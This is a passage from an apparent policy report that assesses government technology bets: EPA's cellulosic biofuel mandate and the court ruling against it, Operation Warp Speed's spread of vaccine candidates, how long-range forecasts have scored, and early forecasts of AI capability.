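In January 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against EPA on this point. Judge Stephen Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that a "projected volume" meant a prediction of what would actually happen. The waiver protected refiners from having to buy fuel that did not exist or pay fines, and a tilted projection would weaken that protection. The requirement to base the projection on EIA's estimate also suggested a neutral method. EPA argued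 that the act's general purpose was to increase renewable fuel, but the court held that a general purpose could not override a specific instruction.

The court defined a tilt as a method in which the expected size of the errors on the high side exceeds the expected size of those on the low side. If f is the forecast and X is actual production, a neutral forecast satisfies

E[max(f − X, 0)] = E[max(X − f, 0)]

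where E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The left side minus the right side equals f − E[X], so the two sides are equal only when the forecast is the average outcome. Suppose the whole industry consists of one plant that will make 10 million gallons if it opens and nothing if it does not, and it has a 30% chance of opening. The neutral forecast is 3 million gallons. It will be 3 million too high 70% of the time and 7 million too low 30% of the time, and both sides of the equation come to 2.1 million. A forecast of 5 million would give 3.5 million on the high side and 1.5 million on the low side.

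Even the neutral forecaster in this example guesses too high in seven years out of ten, so two years of zero production would not prove bias. The court did think the 2011 failure made EPA's persistence look less reasonable, but the stronger evidence of bias was EPA's written statement of its purpose. EIA had no such purpose, and its estimates for 2010, 2011 and 2012 were also far too high.

The court did allow EPA to depart from EIA's figure if it had good reasons, and to use information from producers if it treated that information with caution. DARPA had a similar problem when it asked its own grantees for dates, but in EPA's case a court examined how the agency had used the answers.

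After the ruling, EPA cut the 2012 requirement to zero and later rescinded the 2011 requirement. In August 2013 it set that year's requirement at 6 million gallons, but the oil industry petitioned for a correction. In 2014 the agency replaced that figure with the amount actually produced, as EPA's *2013 Cellulosic Biofuel Standard* explains.

Since 2023 EPA has set the volumes itself, because the schedule in the act ended in 2022. The law requires it to choose cellulosic volumes that it does not expect to waive, and EPA (2026) sets them at the amount it projects the country will use, which is 1.43 billion gallons for 2027. It has still overestimated, and had to cut the 2024 volume from 1.09 billion gallons to 1.01 billion and the 2025 volume from 1.38 billion to 1.21 billion. These errors are proportionally much smaller than the early ones, probably because EPA can now measure an existing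 industry.

### What became of the plants

KiOR, which used heat and a catalyst to turn wood chips into fuel, opened the country's first commercial-scale cellulosic plant in Mississippi in 2012. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Three more plants opened that year in Iowa and Kansas, with a combined capacity of up to 52 million gallons a year, according to the 2015 briefing. Meeting the 2022 volume would have taken about 300 times that capacity.

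The Spanish company Abengoa, which built the Kansas plant, sought protection from its creditors in late 2015. The plant stopped production, and another company bought it in 2016. In Iowa, the ethanol producer POET and its Dutch partner DSM spent years trying to make their pretreatment equipment work reliably. They paused commercial production at the end of 2019 and blamed EPA's management of the mandate. DuPont opened an even larger plant in Iowa in 2015 and decided to sell it two years later. The German company Verbio bought it and converted it to make biogas from corn stalks.

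The third 2014 plant was a small addition to an ordinary corn ethanol plant and used the fiber left over from the kernels. This approach has done better, because the fiber is already on site and the extra equipment is fairly cheap. Experts told GAO in 2016 that several corn ethanol producers were already using it. But they estimated that adding the equipment to every corn ethanol plant in the country would yield no more than about 750 million gallons a year, less than 5% of the 2022 volume.

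### Can a mandate force a technology into being?

A technology-forcing law sets a standard that nobody can yet meet and relies on penalties to make companies find a way to meet it. This can work. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90% within a few years. They protested and won some delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Courts have upheld such rules when the agency identified the main steps needed to develop the technology and gave plausible reasons to think the industry could complete them in time.

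Williams saw an important difference between the biofuel mandate and the rules for carmakers, who could hire engineers to redesign their cars and faced the penalty themselves if they failed. Williams summarized the message to cellulosic companies as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those companies had the expertise and would earn the profits, but refiners faced the penalty.

Defenders of the mandate can reply that it was meant to guarantee a market so that investors would pay for plants, and that the yearly waiver undermined this guarantee. An investor in a plant that will run for 20 years needs to know that the requirement will still exist in ten, but the waiver meant that it would shrink to whatever the industry managed to produce. The 2015 briefing reports that investors feared this. EPA's late rules made the fear worse, and experts told GAO that investors discounted the mandate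 and the tax credits because they did not trust these policies to last.

This argument probably explains why some plants were never built, but not why the existing ones produced so little. From 2010 to 2012 EPA's original requirement was higher than production, so refiners had a reason to buy every gallon that anyone could make. The country produced none in 2011, even though a producer could receive a federal tax credit of up to $1.01 a gallon and, judging by the waiver credit price, refiners would have paid a premium of about $1.13 on top of that. High oil prices from 2011 to the middle of 2014 should have helped too. When EPA offered the same credits to producers of landfill gas, who already had a working technology, production jumped within weeks.

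The tilt the court struck down was also too small to matter much. For 2012, the gap between EPA's and EIA's projections was 1.75 million gallons, worth about $1.4 million at that year's waiver credit price. Really trying to force the technology would have meant enforcing a target closer to the act's 500 million gallons. Refiners would then have paid penalties for not buying fuel that did not exist, and most of the pressure would still have fallen on them rather than on the fuel's producers.

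The correction mechanism kept the cost to refiners low. In 2011 they bought about 4.2 million waiver credits for $4.8 million and met the rest of the requirement with leftover credits from the 2005 law. Investors and taxpayers stood to lose more. By one estimate in the 2015 briefing, federal agencies had provided $928.4 million in grants and loan guarantees since 2007 to eight companies that planned commercial cellulosic plants. The shortfall also undermined the mandate's climate goal. Cellulosic fuel had to produce at least 60% less greenhouse gas than gasoline or diesel, compared with 20% less for corn ethanol from new plants. GAO concluded that the program was unlikely to achieve the emission cuts Congress had envisioned.

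## Operation Warp Speed: a bet that paid off, and how it was spread

On May 15, 2020, four months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. Like the biofuel mandate, it set a target quantity and date, in this case 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on December 11 and Moderna's on December 18, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). No earlier vaccine against a new disease had taken less than four years to develop. Most of the doses came later than officials had promised, but the vaccines themselves were ready on time, months earlier than most forecasters had expected.

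### Six candidates on three platforms

A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that a company can adapt to a new disease by changing the target. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes six vaccine candidates on three platforms. All six train the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which the COVID-19 virus uses to enter human cells.

Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, wrapped messenger RNA (mRNA) in tiny particles of fat. The body's cells follow the mRNA's genetic instructions to make the coronavirus's spike protein. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson's Janssen put the DNA code for the spike into a cold virus that cannot reproduce, known as a viral vector. Novavax, and Sanofi with its partner GSK, made the spike protein in factories and added an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Of the three platforms, only protein had produced a licensed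 vaccine when the program began.

Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, and his colleague Matthew Hepburn explained the strategy in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020). They aimed for two vaccine candidates on each of four platforms. Merck and the nonprofit IAVI worked on a candidate for the fourth platform, which used a virus that can still reproduce. Officials looked for candidates with good early data that could enter large trials between July and November 2020, on platforms that could supply more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. These criteria favored the two newer platforms, which companies could adapt and scale up quickly.

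### Paying before the results

Companies normally develop a vaccine one step at a time. They test its safety in a few dozen people (phase 1), then test it in a few hundred (phase 2) and then in thousands (phase 3). Each phase costs more than the last, so waiting for results before starting the next one limits how much the company loses if the vaccine fails.

Warp Speed paid companies to overlap the steps of vaccine development. One company told GAO that it normally spends six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks. Every company in phase 3 by January 2021 had started that phase before finishing phase 1. At least half began human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying on data from other vaccines on the same platform or running the animal studies at the same time. But all six companies tested their vaccines on small groups before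 large ones.

Companies also made doses while the trials were running. 1619 Education reports that hundreds of millions of them could have been thrown away. Concurrency had helped ruin Future Combat Systems, but a failed vaccine trial would not have forced anyone to redesign the other vaccines.

The possible waste was small compared with the value of the time saved. Suppose 100 million doses cost $2 billion and the vaccine has a 40% chance of working. A government that waits for the results pays only if the vaccine works, so buying early wastes $1.2 billion on average (60% of $2 billion). Buying early is still worthwhile if getting a working vaccine months sooner is worth more than $3 billion ($1.2 billion divided by 40%), which the American economy produces in little more than an hour.

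The government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020, according to GAO. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* puts spending on development and advance purchases at more than $18 billion, and *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* gives a total of $29.2 billion for purchase orders. Pfizer took part only by selling doses. Its first contract promised about $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine.

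### What forecasters expected

In early 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, estimated that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine* (Jacobson, 2020) cited experts who thought this was plausible and that a vaccine might come even sooner. But an expert quoted in *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (Akpan, 2020) said meeting that timeline would be "absolutely unprecedented". Geoffrey Porges, a stock analyst, expected a widely available vaccine in two to three years, according to BioPharma Dive. After officials set a target of the end of 2020, almost all experts thought it too optimistic, according to Discover's *The Time of Trials*.

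Other forecasters made predictions precise enough to score. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, employs "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* published their estimate in May 2020. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey of 28 vaccine experts from the summer of 2020. *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu) combined the forecasts of a small panel, including forecasts of efficacy, the share of cases that a vaccine prevents. About half the panel were scientists and half were experienced forecasters.

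| Forecasters | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, May 2020 | 9% chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021 | Americans had received about 150 million doses by then |
| Kane and colleagues' experts, June and July 2020 | First large trial reports results in March 2021 | November 2020 |
| The same experts | Vaccine open to the general public in September or October 2021 | April 2021 in the United States |
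| McAndrew and colleagues' panel, June 2020 | First US or EU approval in May 2021 | December 2020 |
| The same panel | First vaccine with at least 70% efficacy in August 2021 | November 2020 |

All these forecasts were too slow, most of them by four or five months. The superforecasters' 9% forecast has a Brier score of 0.83, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The panel's forecast of the approval date was better than its central estimate suggests, because its 80% range, November 2020 to August 2022, included the actual date.

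Forecasters also improved quickly. Saloni Dattani wrote in UnHerd (2020) that the superforecasters' average had risen to 70% by September and 98% by December. By September, the panel's estimate for an emergency authorization had moved to January 2021. But in October, *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) still gave only a 50% chance of a successful vaccine by the end of April 2021.

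Dattani suspected that the superforecasters had relied too much on cautious experts and on how long vaccines take in normal times. Normal times were a misleading reference class. Vaccines usually took 10 to 15 years, and Thompson (2020), in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, pointed out that fewer than 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. But much of the usual time goes on raising money, waiting for permission and reviewing one phase before paying for the next, and Warp Speed shortened those delays. Forecasters could have used the old record to estimate how long a trial takes, then asked how much of the remaining time money could remove.

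Officials made the opposite mistake about quantity. Slaoui promised "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses. Factories waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, and few plants had spare capacity to fill vials. The country did not receive its 300 millionth dose until about the start of May.

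### How the candidates fared

The table shows the main federal deal for each vaccine, taken from ANCOR's *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022), and the readiness level GAO assigned it in January 2021. GAO used a version of the scale for medicines, on which level 6 covers early human trials and level 8 means the vaccine has passed its main trials. A later briefing by the Congressional Research Service also lists the Merck project, which received much less money.

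| Vaccine | Platform | Federal deal | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 8 | US authorization on December 11, 2020; 95% efficacy |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | 8 | US authorization on December 18, 2020; 94% efficacy |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | 7 | US authorization on February 27, 2021; 66% efficacy; restrictions in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
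| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | 7 | British authorization in December 2020; none in the United States |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.67 billion | 6 | US authorization in July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | 6 | European approval of a later version in November 2022; none in the United States |
| Merck/IAVI | Reproducing virus | About $38 million | None given | Merck stopped work in January 2021 after weak immune responses |

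Only the two mRNA vaccines met the January 2021 deadline. Janssen's vaccine came 11 weeks after Pfizer's, and Novavax's came 19 months after Pfizer's. Sanofi and GSK lost months because the first version of their vaccine produced too weak an immune response in older people.

### The gain from spreading the bet

Suppose that each of the three main platforms had a 40% chance of producing a good vaccine, an invented but reasonable figure. If the chances were independent, all three would fail about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and at least one would succeed about 78% of the time. If the platforms could only succeed or fail together, the chance of a good vaccine would be 40%, and the second and third platforms would add only extra doses.

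Unlike Strategic Computing's land vehicle, Operation Warp Speed needed only one of its vaccine candidates to work. But they all depended on the spike protein, and in spring 2020 nobody had proved that this was the right target. Choosing the wrong target can delay a vaccine for decades. Researchers spent more than 50 years looking for a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which kills many infants, partly because their candidates showed the immune system a viral protein in the wrong shape.

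One way to include this risk is to treat the 40% as the product of two probabilities, the chance that the spike is a good target and the chance that a platform works if it is.

| Chance that the spike is a good target | Chance that each platform then works | Chance of at least one vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 78% |
| 90% | 44% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 67% | 58% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% |

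The evidence available in spring 2020 supports a figure of 70 to 75%, much closer to 78% than to 40%. Thompson noted that the new virus was about 80% identical to the SARS virus, which also uses a spike protein and which scientists had studied for years. Dattani added that most patients cleared the virus on their own, that it mutated slowly and that vaccines against other coronaviruses already worked in animals. An 80% or 90% chance that the spike was a good target therefore seems fair. The later success of all three platforms is weaker evidence, because linked bets tend to succeed or fail together.

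The six candidates' chances of success were linked, so the chance that at least one would work was lower than the 95% implied by six independent bets at 40% each. Vaccines on the same platform had similar results. The two mRNA vaccines arrived a week apart with almost the same efficacy, and both protein vaccines were late. Some candidates also shared factories. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore plant that made both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines mixed up ingredients and ruined about 15 million Janssen doses.

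The strongest evidence for spreading the bet is that people would probably have chosen the wrong platform. In July 2020, McAndrew and colleagues' panel estimated a 19% chance that a protein vaccine would have less than 50% efficacy, compared with 30% for DNA and RNA vaccines and 35% for viral vectors. A government with money for only one platform could reasonably have picked protein, which also had the best record. It might then have waited until July 2022 for a vaccine, although Novavax might have finished its protein vaccine sooner with more funding and less competition for supplies.

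### What made the bet easier

Scientists had done much of the hardest work before Warp Speed began. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* describes decades of research on stabilizing mRNA and on the fat particles that carry it. Researchers had also learned from RSV how to hold a viral protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, and most of the Warp Speed candidates used the same idea for the spike. Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine sequence on January 13, 2020, two days after China shared the genome. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, the first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. Moderna was thus in phase 1, the step that leads to readiness level 6, two months before Warp Speed existed. By contrast, the Army had started Future Combat Systems with most of its critical technologies below that level.

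A vaccine also has a clear test. Companies give the vaccine to half the volunteers and a placebo to the rest, then count infections. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group fell ill. The groups were about the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. ANCOR notes that the FDA had said in advance that it wanted at least 50%. Nobody had a comparable test of whether information could replace armor. The pandemic's severity also made the test quick, because a trial cannot finish until enough people catch the disease.

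Vaccine makers were also sure of a buyer, because the government agreed to buy a fixed number of doses at a fixed price, whereas makers of cellulosic fuel had to guess how far the government would cut the required volume each year.

### A lucky exception?

One objection is that Warp Speed appears here only because it worked, and that a similar program might easily have failed. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, predicted that a vaccine against AIDS would be ready for testing in about two years, but there is still no AIDS vaccine. The Nation's *How Long Will It Take Until There's a Vaccine?* compared her prediction with Fauci's in the spring of 2020 and raised the possibility that his would turn out the same way.

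One success is indeed little evidence of how often such programs succeed, but the objection is weaker as an explanation of why this one did. Slaoui and Hepburn published their reasons for spreading the bet in August 2020, before any large trial had reported results, so nobody invented the strategy afterwards to explain the outcome. Success also wasn't limited to one lucky candidate, since *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a review from early 2022, counts 33 vaccines approved in at least one country.

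That wide success suggests that much of the luck was in facing a virus that vaccines could work against. HIV mutates quickly, and the immune system almost never clears it without help, so vaccine candidates on many different platforms have failed for the same reasons. If there had been only a 10% chance that any vaccine could work against the coronavirus, adding platforms could not have raised the odds of success above 10%.

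## Which errors recur across the cases

The four disappointing bets went wrong in different ways. Operation Warp Speed made some of the same mistakes but succeeded. The table lists five forecasting errors, then five errors in how governments arranged and managed their bets. "Partly" means the error affected only some of the program or did limited harm.

| Error | Strategic Computing | Future Combat Systems | Additive manufacturing | Cellulosic mandate | Warp Speed |
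|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who needed the money set the dates | Yes: DARPA asked its own grantees | Yes: Army leaders chose 2010 before the technical assessment | No: the institute had no deadline | Partly: a trade group vouched for the volumes | Partly: program officials chose the date, then met it |
| Every step had to succeed on time | Yes: the land vehicle needed five advances at once | Yes: thin armor needed the network and the interceptors | No: each printed part succeeds or fails alone | Yes: a plant needed every stage to work at scale | No: one vaccine was enough |
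| Officials or supporters took a demonstration for a product | Partly: a slow cockpit simulation led to plans for real aircraft | Partly: the Army took war games as confirmation | Yes: many success stories were one-off trials | Yes: supporters called an untried industry nearly proven | No: large trials came first |
| Forecasters took capability for adoption | Partly: the Army had no requirement for a robot scout | Unclear: no brigade got the full equipment | Yes: few printable parts were worth printing | No: the law created the buyers | No: the government had ordered the doses |
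| Planners overrated a rival | Yes: Japan's project fell short | No: the Army misjudged the kind of war | No: no rival drove the first award | No: Congress misjudged oil imports | No: the opponent was a virus |
| Everything rested on one design | Partly: hand-written rules ran through all three applications | Yes: one network tied the brigade together | No: many members tried many methods | Partly: processes varied, but all used bulky plant matter | Partly: three platforms shared one viral target |
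| Buying or building came before proof | Yes: the vehicle ran before key vision contracts began | Yes: 42 of 52 critical technologies were immature | No: the first award paid for development | Yes: the volumes became law before a commercial plant existed | Yes: factories made doses during the trials |
| Nobody agreed when to stop | Yes: DARPA said its time lines were not a closed schedule | Partly: Congress added a go/no-go review in 2006 | Partly: the Pentagon did not know how much it printed | Partly: waivers cut each year's volume but kept the schedule | No: the FDA named a minimum efficacy in advance |
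| Useful parts disappeared at the end | Partly: parallel computing survived under another name | Partly: a few items were still in development by 2012 | Does not apply: the work continues | Partly: one plant switched to biogas and others stopped | No: the vaccines reached the public |
| Nobody reviewed the results | Yes: DARPA stopped funding its own history | No: the Army commissioned RAND's study | Partly: nobody has measured what the institute added | No: GAO and a court examined it | No: GAO audited it as it ran |

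### What the successful bet had in common with the others

Some of these errors are rare. Only DARPA clearly overrated a rival, and only in additive manufacturing was confusing capability with adoption the main problem. Governments also underrate rivals. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes how American officials expected a long lead in missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. In 1971 the defense secretary called them the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon built its own, using larger missiles.

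Warp Speed paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, aimed every candidate at the same viral protein and followed a deadline its own officials had set. None of these choices is enough to make a program fail. Buying technology before it was proven did more harm in Future Combat Systems, whose parts depended on one another.

All four disappointments share, at least partly, two errors that were absent from Warp Speed: mistaking a demonstration for a product and having no agreed point at which to stop. Both may come from the lack of a clear test. In Warp Speed, officials could use one trial result to decide both whether a vaccine worked and whether to drop it.

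Five cases can't establish this, however plausible it is. Suppose each error had an independent 50% chance of appearing in each case. A given error would then appear in all four failures and not in the success one time in 32, and at least one of ten errors would fit that pattern about 27% of the time. Anyone filling in such a table also knows which bet succeeded, which makes it easier to find fault with the other four.

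### Forecasting whether and forecasting when

Studies of large batches of forecasts are a better test, because researchers can choose the forecasts by subject and date without regard to how they turned out. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, both then at the US Army Research Laboratory, looked for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described military technology in 2020. Their paper, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, takes 81 specific statements about ground warfare from five sources, including a news magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world.

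Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 therefore had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, some of them about subjects such as population and the economy. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how a panel judged 100 predictions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 about the rest of the century.

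| Study | Forecasts scored | Counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 about ground warfare | Available by 2020 | 76%, as an average rating |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 about technology | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38 to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 were about technology | Within 30% of the forecast period | About 35% overall, 37% for technology |
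| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 about the years to 2000 | Good and timely, in the panel's judgment | Under 50% |

The gap between 76% and 14% comes partly from the scoring. A 1996 forecast that a technology would exist in 2020 looks 24 years ahead, so the 30% rule allows any arrival date from about 2013 to 2027. If the technology arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong. If it arrived in 2025, they would reach the opposite verdicts.

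One of the 81 statements forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout in 2020, and seven of the nine assessors who rated it called it entirely true. DARPA had failed in an earlier ten-year plan to produce much the same kind of robot scout by the early 1990s.

Forecasters seem to be better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Fye and colleagues found that expert judgment produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at dates. DARPA had asked experts for dates, which they are worse at predicting. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti recommended that NATO use long-range forecasts to manage military research. That is sensible because a research manager choosing fields to fund can tolerate an error of several years, unlike a navy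 scrapping its ships by a fixed date.

The 76% figure is also generous. Forecasters often wrote that a technology was possible if research went well, and Kott and Perconti removed such conditions. They did not score cost or adoption, or count technologies the forecasters missed. They consider this last omission a far more serious limitation than their assessors' subjective readings.

One of the five sources was the Army After Next project, whose war games led to Future Combat Systems. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the sources, so the average does not show how accurate that project's forecasts were. But even an excellent forecast for the 2020s would not have supported the Army's 2010 deadline.

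Forecasts about information were much more accurate than forecasts about physical effects. Those about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87 for accuracy, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. This pattern is only a rough guide, since Strategic Computing's forecasts held up for computer speed but not for vision software.

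The evidence conflicts on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the forecast period lengthens, but in Mullins's sample, forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time and ten-year forecasts 34%. The scoring rule favors longer forecasts, because it allows a 30-year forecast nine years of error in either direction and a ten-year forecast three. Mullins's comparison of forecasting methods is also fragile. Expert forecasts succeeded 16% of the time and quantitative trend forecasts 48%, but a single 1964 RAND study supplied all but one of the expert forecasts.

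Both studies found that forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early. The main dates in Strategic Computing, Future Combat Systems and the cellulosic mandate were all too early, so those cases are a poor guide to technology forecasts in general. Outside forecasters predicted dates for Warp Speed that were too late, which fits the wider record just as well.

Open Philanthropy is skeptical of all this evidence in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. The foundation commissioned Mullins's study and still found it hard to learn from. Old forecasts are often vague and seldom come with probabilities. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how hard they were to get right. A forecaster can score well just by predicting that the world's population will keep growing. Without a simple method to compare against, such as extending the previous trend, a success rate of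 35% could be impressive or poor. Mullins did find that forecasts beat random guesses, but the foundation doesn't find that comparison convincing.

### Why approved projects run over

Government projects often cost more and take longer than planned. Novelty cannot be the whole explanation, since the rail and road projects Flyvbjerg studied also ran well over budget on average. He argues that honest mistakes should produce about as many underruns as overruns, and blames optimism and deliberately low estimates by people who want approval.

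Lin explains why a program manager might do this. Programs compete for money, and one that loses its budget early never gets a chance to prove itself, so a manager has little reason to be candid about problems. The manager may also sincerely believe the optimistic version. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, and the effect on the budget is much the same. RAND found a related habit in Future Combat Systems, where managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

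One-sided errors can also arise when every forecaster is honest. Suppose five teams propose projects that would each cost $100 million, and each team's estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but a government that funds the cheapest proposal will pick an $80 million estimate unless all five teams guessed high, which happens one time in 32. The average winning estimate is therefore $81.25 million, and the project costs $100 million, an apparent overrun of 23%. Delivery dates are skewed in the same way if the government favors the team that promises the earliest one.

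This would explain why forecasts in magazines and reports are sometimes too early and sometimes too late, while approved programs mostly run late. Writers didn't have to beat a competitor's date to publish a prediction. It also means that an agency could replace every dishonest forecaster and still see overruns, though probably smaller ones.

GAO's 2026 assessment of weapons programs fits this account. It covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, in which the Pentagon plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion. The average time to deliver a first usable capability has risen to more than 12 years. GAO expects it to rise further because some programs postponed important milestones during the past year but left their delivery dates unchanged. Nine programs that joined the Pentagon's fast-track route with several immature technologies had made only limited progress in maturing them.

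Immature technology is not the only cause of these problems. In its 2025 assessment, GAO also attributed growing costs to inflation, which is weak evidence about anyone's judgment of a technology. GAO also looks at the most expensive programs, and a program can become expensive by going wrong. The sample favors programs that survived, too. GAO sent questionnaires to an Army armored vehicle program and a Navy hypersonic missile program, but left them out of its individual assessments because they were cancelled before it finished.

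### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of famous failures cannot show how often bets fail, because it leaves out the successes. It also cannot show that an error causes failure, because the same error may be just as common in successes that nobody investigates.

In a hypothetical set of 100 technology bets, 50 fail, and 45 of those failures involved buying the technology before it was proven. A historian who studied only the failures would find this error in 90% of them and would probably blame it. But if 40 of the 50 successes also made the error, then bets with it failed 53% of the time (45 out of 85) and bets without it failed 33% of the time (5 out of 15). The error still matters, but much less than the historian would think. If 45 of the successes had made it, the failure rate would be 50% with or without it.

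The satellite navigation system GPS succeeded despite a familiar flaw. According to Lin, government auditors criticized it in 1977 because its military users had not formally established that they needed it. The Army had not asked for DARPA's robot scout either. If GPS had failed, the lack of an established need would look like an obvious reason.

GAO compared cost growth in weapon programs that began with immature technology and in programs that began with mature technology. This is closer to the evidence needed because it includes programs that did not make the error. It supports the view that buying technology before it is proven is costly. But programs that start with mature technology are usually less ambitious, and a program can overrun its budget without failing. Nobody seems to have assembled comparable figures for programs that set dates to win funding or that had no point at which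 to stop.

Lists of failures also omit the bets that governments never made, because a forecast that is too pessimistic leaves no cancelled program behind. If the US government had accepted the superforecasters' early odds on a vaccine and waited for results before buying doses, the resulting harm might never have appeared in an audit. Lists of past predictions don't settle whether long-range forecasting works either, because, as Open Philanthropy notes, believers tend to list the predictions that came true and skeptics the ones that failed badly.

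### Should a research funder expect most projects to fail?

Defenders of agencies such as DARPA argue that a funder of high-risk research should expect most of its projects to fail, and that a high success rate would mean it was being too cautious. Suppose an agency with DARPA's estimated failure rate of 85% spends $1 billion on 20 projects, and each success is worth $1 billion. It can expect three successes, worth $3 billion in total. A list of the 17 failures would make the program look bad, even though that many failures would be normal for a good program of this kind.

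Funding many risky projects makes sense when their outcomes are independent. If 20 independent projects each have a 15% chance of success, there is only about a 4% chance that all of them will fail. But if they all depend on one advance that has a 15% chance of arriving, the expected return is the same and the agency has an 85% chance of getting nothing. Strategic Computing fell between these two cases, since its speech and hardware work succeeded while its expert systems failed together.

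How much the funder loses also matters. CNAS's *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020) proposed investing in unlikely but potentially revolutionary fields, such as quantum computing, as a hedge against surprise, while warning the Pentagon not to count on them being ready soon. The Navy's rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, can be defended as such a hedge. Lin reports that it cost about $500 million over 15 years before the Navy cancelled it in 2021, because barrels wore out quickly and ships could not easily supply enough power. The result was disappointing, but the loss was tolerable. The Army, by contrast, took money from its existing forces to pay for research on new ones, and the cellulosic mandate put legal obligations on refiners who had no control over the technology. A research funder cannot average out losses like these over many small projects.

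The argument can also excuse too much. If an agency is allowed to fail 85% of the time, no single failure counts against it, and the only fair test is what its whole portfolio produced. Nobody in government added up those results for Strategic Computing.

Some optimism is necessary, because nobody would attempt a hard project that everyone expected to fail. But a funder can be optimistic about the value of trying and still give honest odds of success. DARPA's 1983 plan gave Congress dates but no estimate of how likely the program was to meet them.

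## How forecasts of AI capability have fared

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. In the 1950s and 1960s, the field's founders expected progress to come sooner than it did. From 2021 to 2023, AI researchers and professional forecasters underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. Most predictions of when AI would change driving, programming and employment have been too early.

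### The founders' dates

Herbert Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. This took 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 his date was 16 years later, about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

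Muehlhauser (2016) studied these predictions for Open Philanthropy to examine the common argument that AI has always been overhyped, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. He found real hype, which peaked between 1956 and 1973, but also found that people have since exaggerated it. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs with rough surroundings or face-to-face contact. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, and Minsky denied making the prediction.

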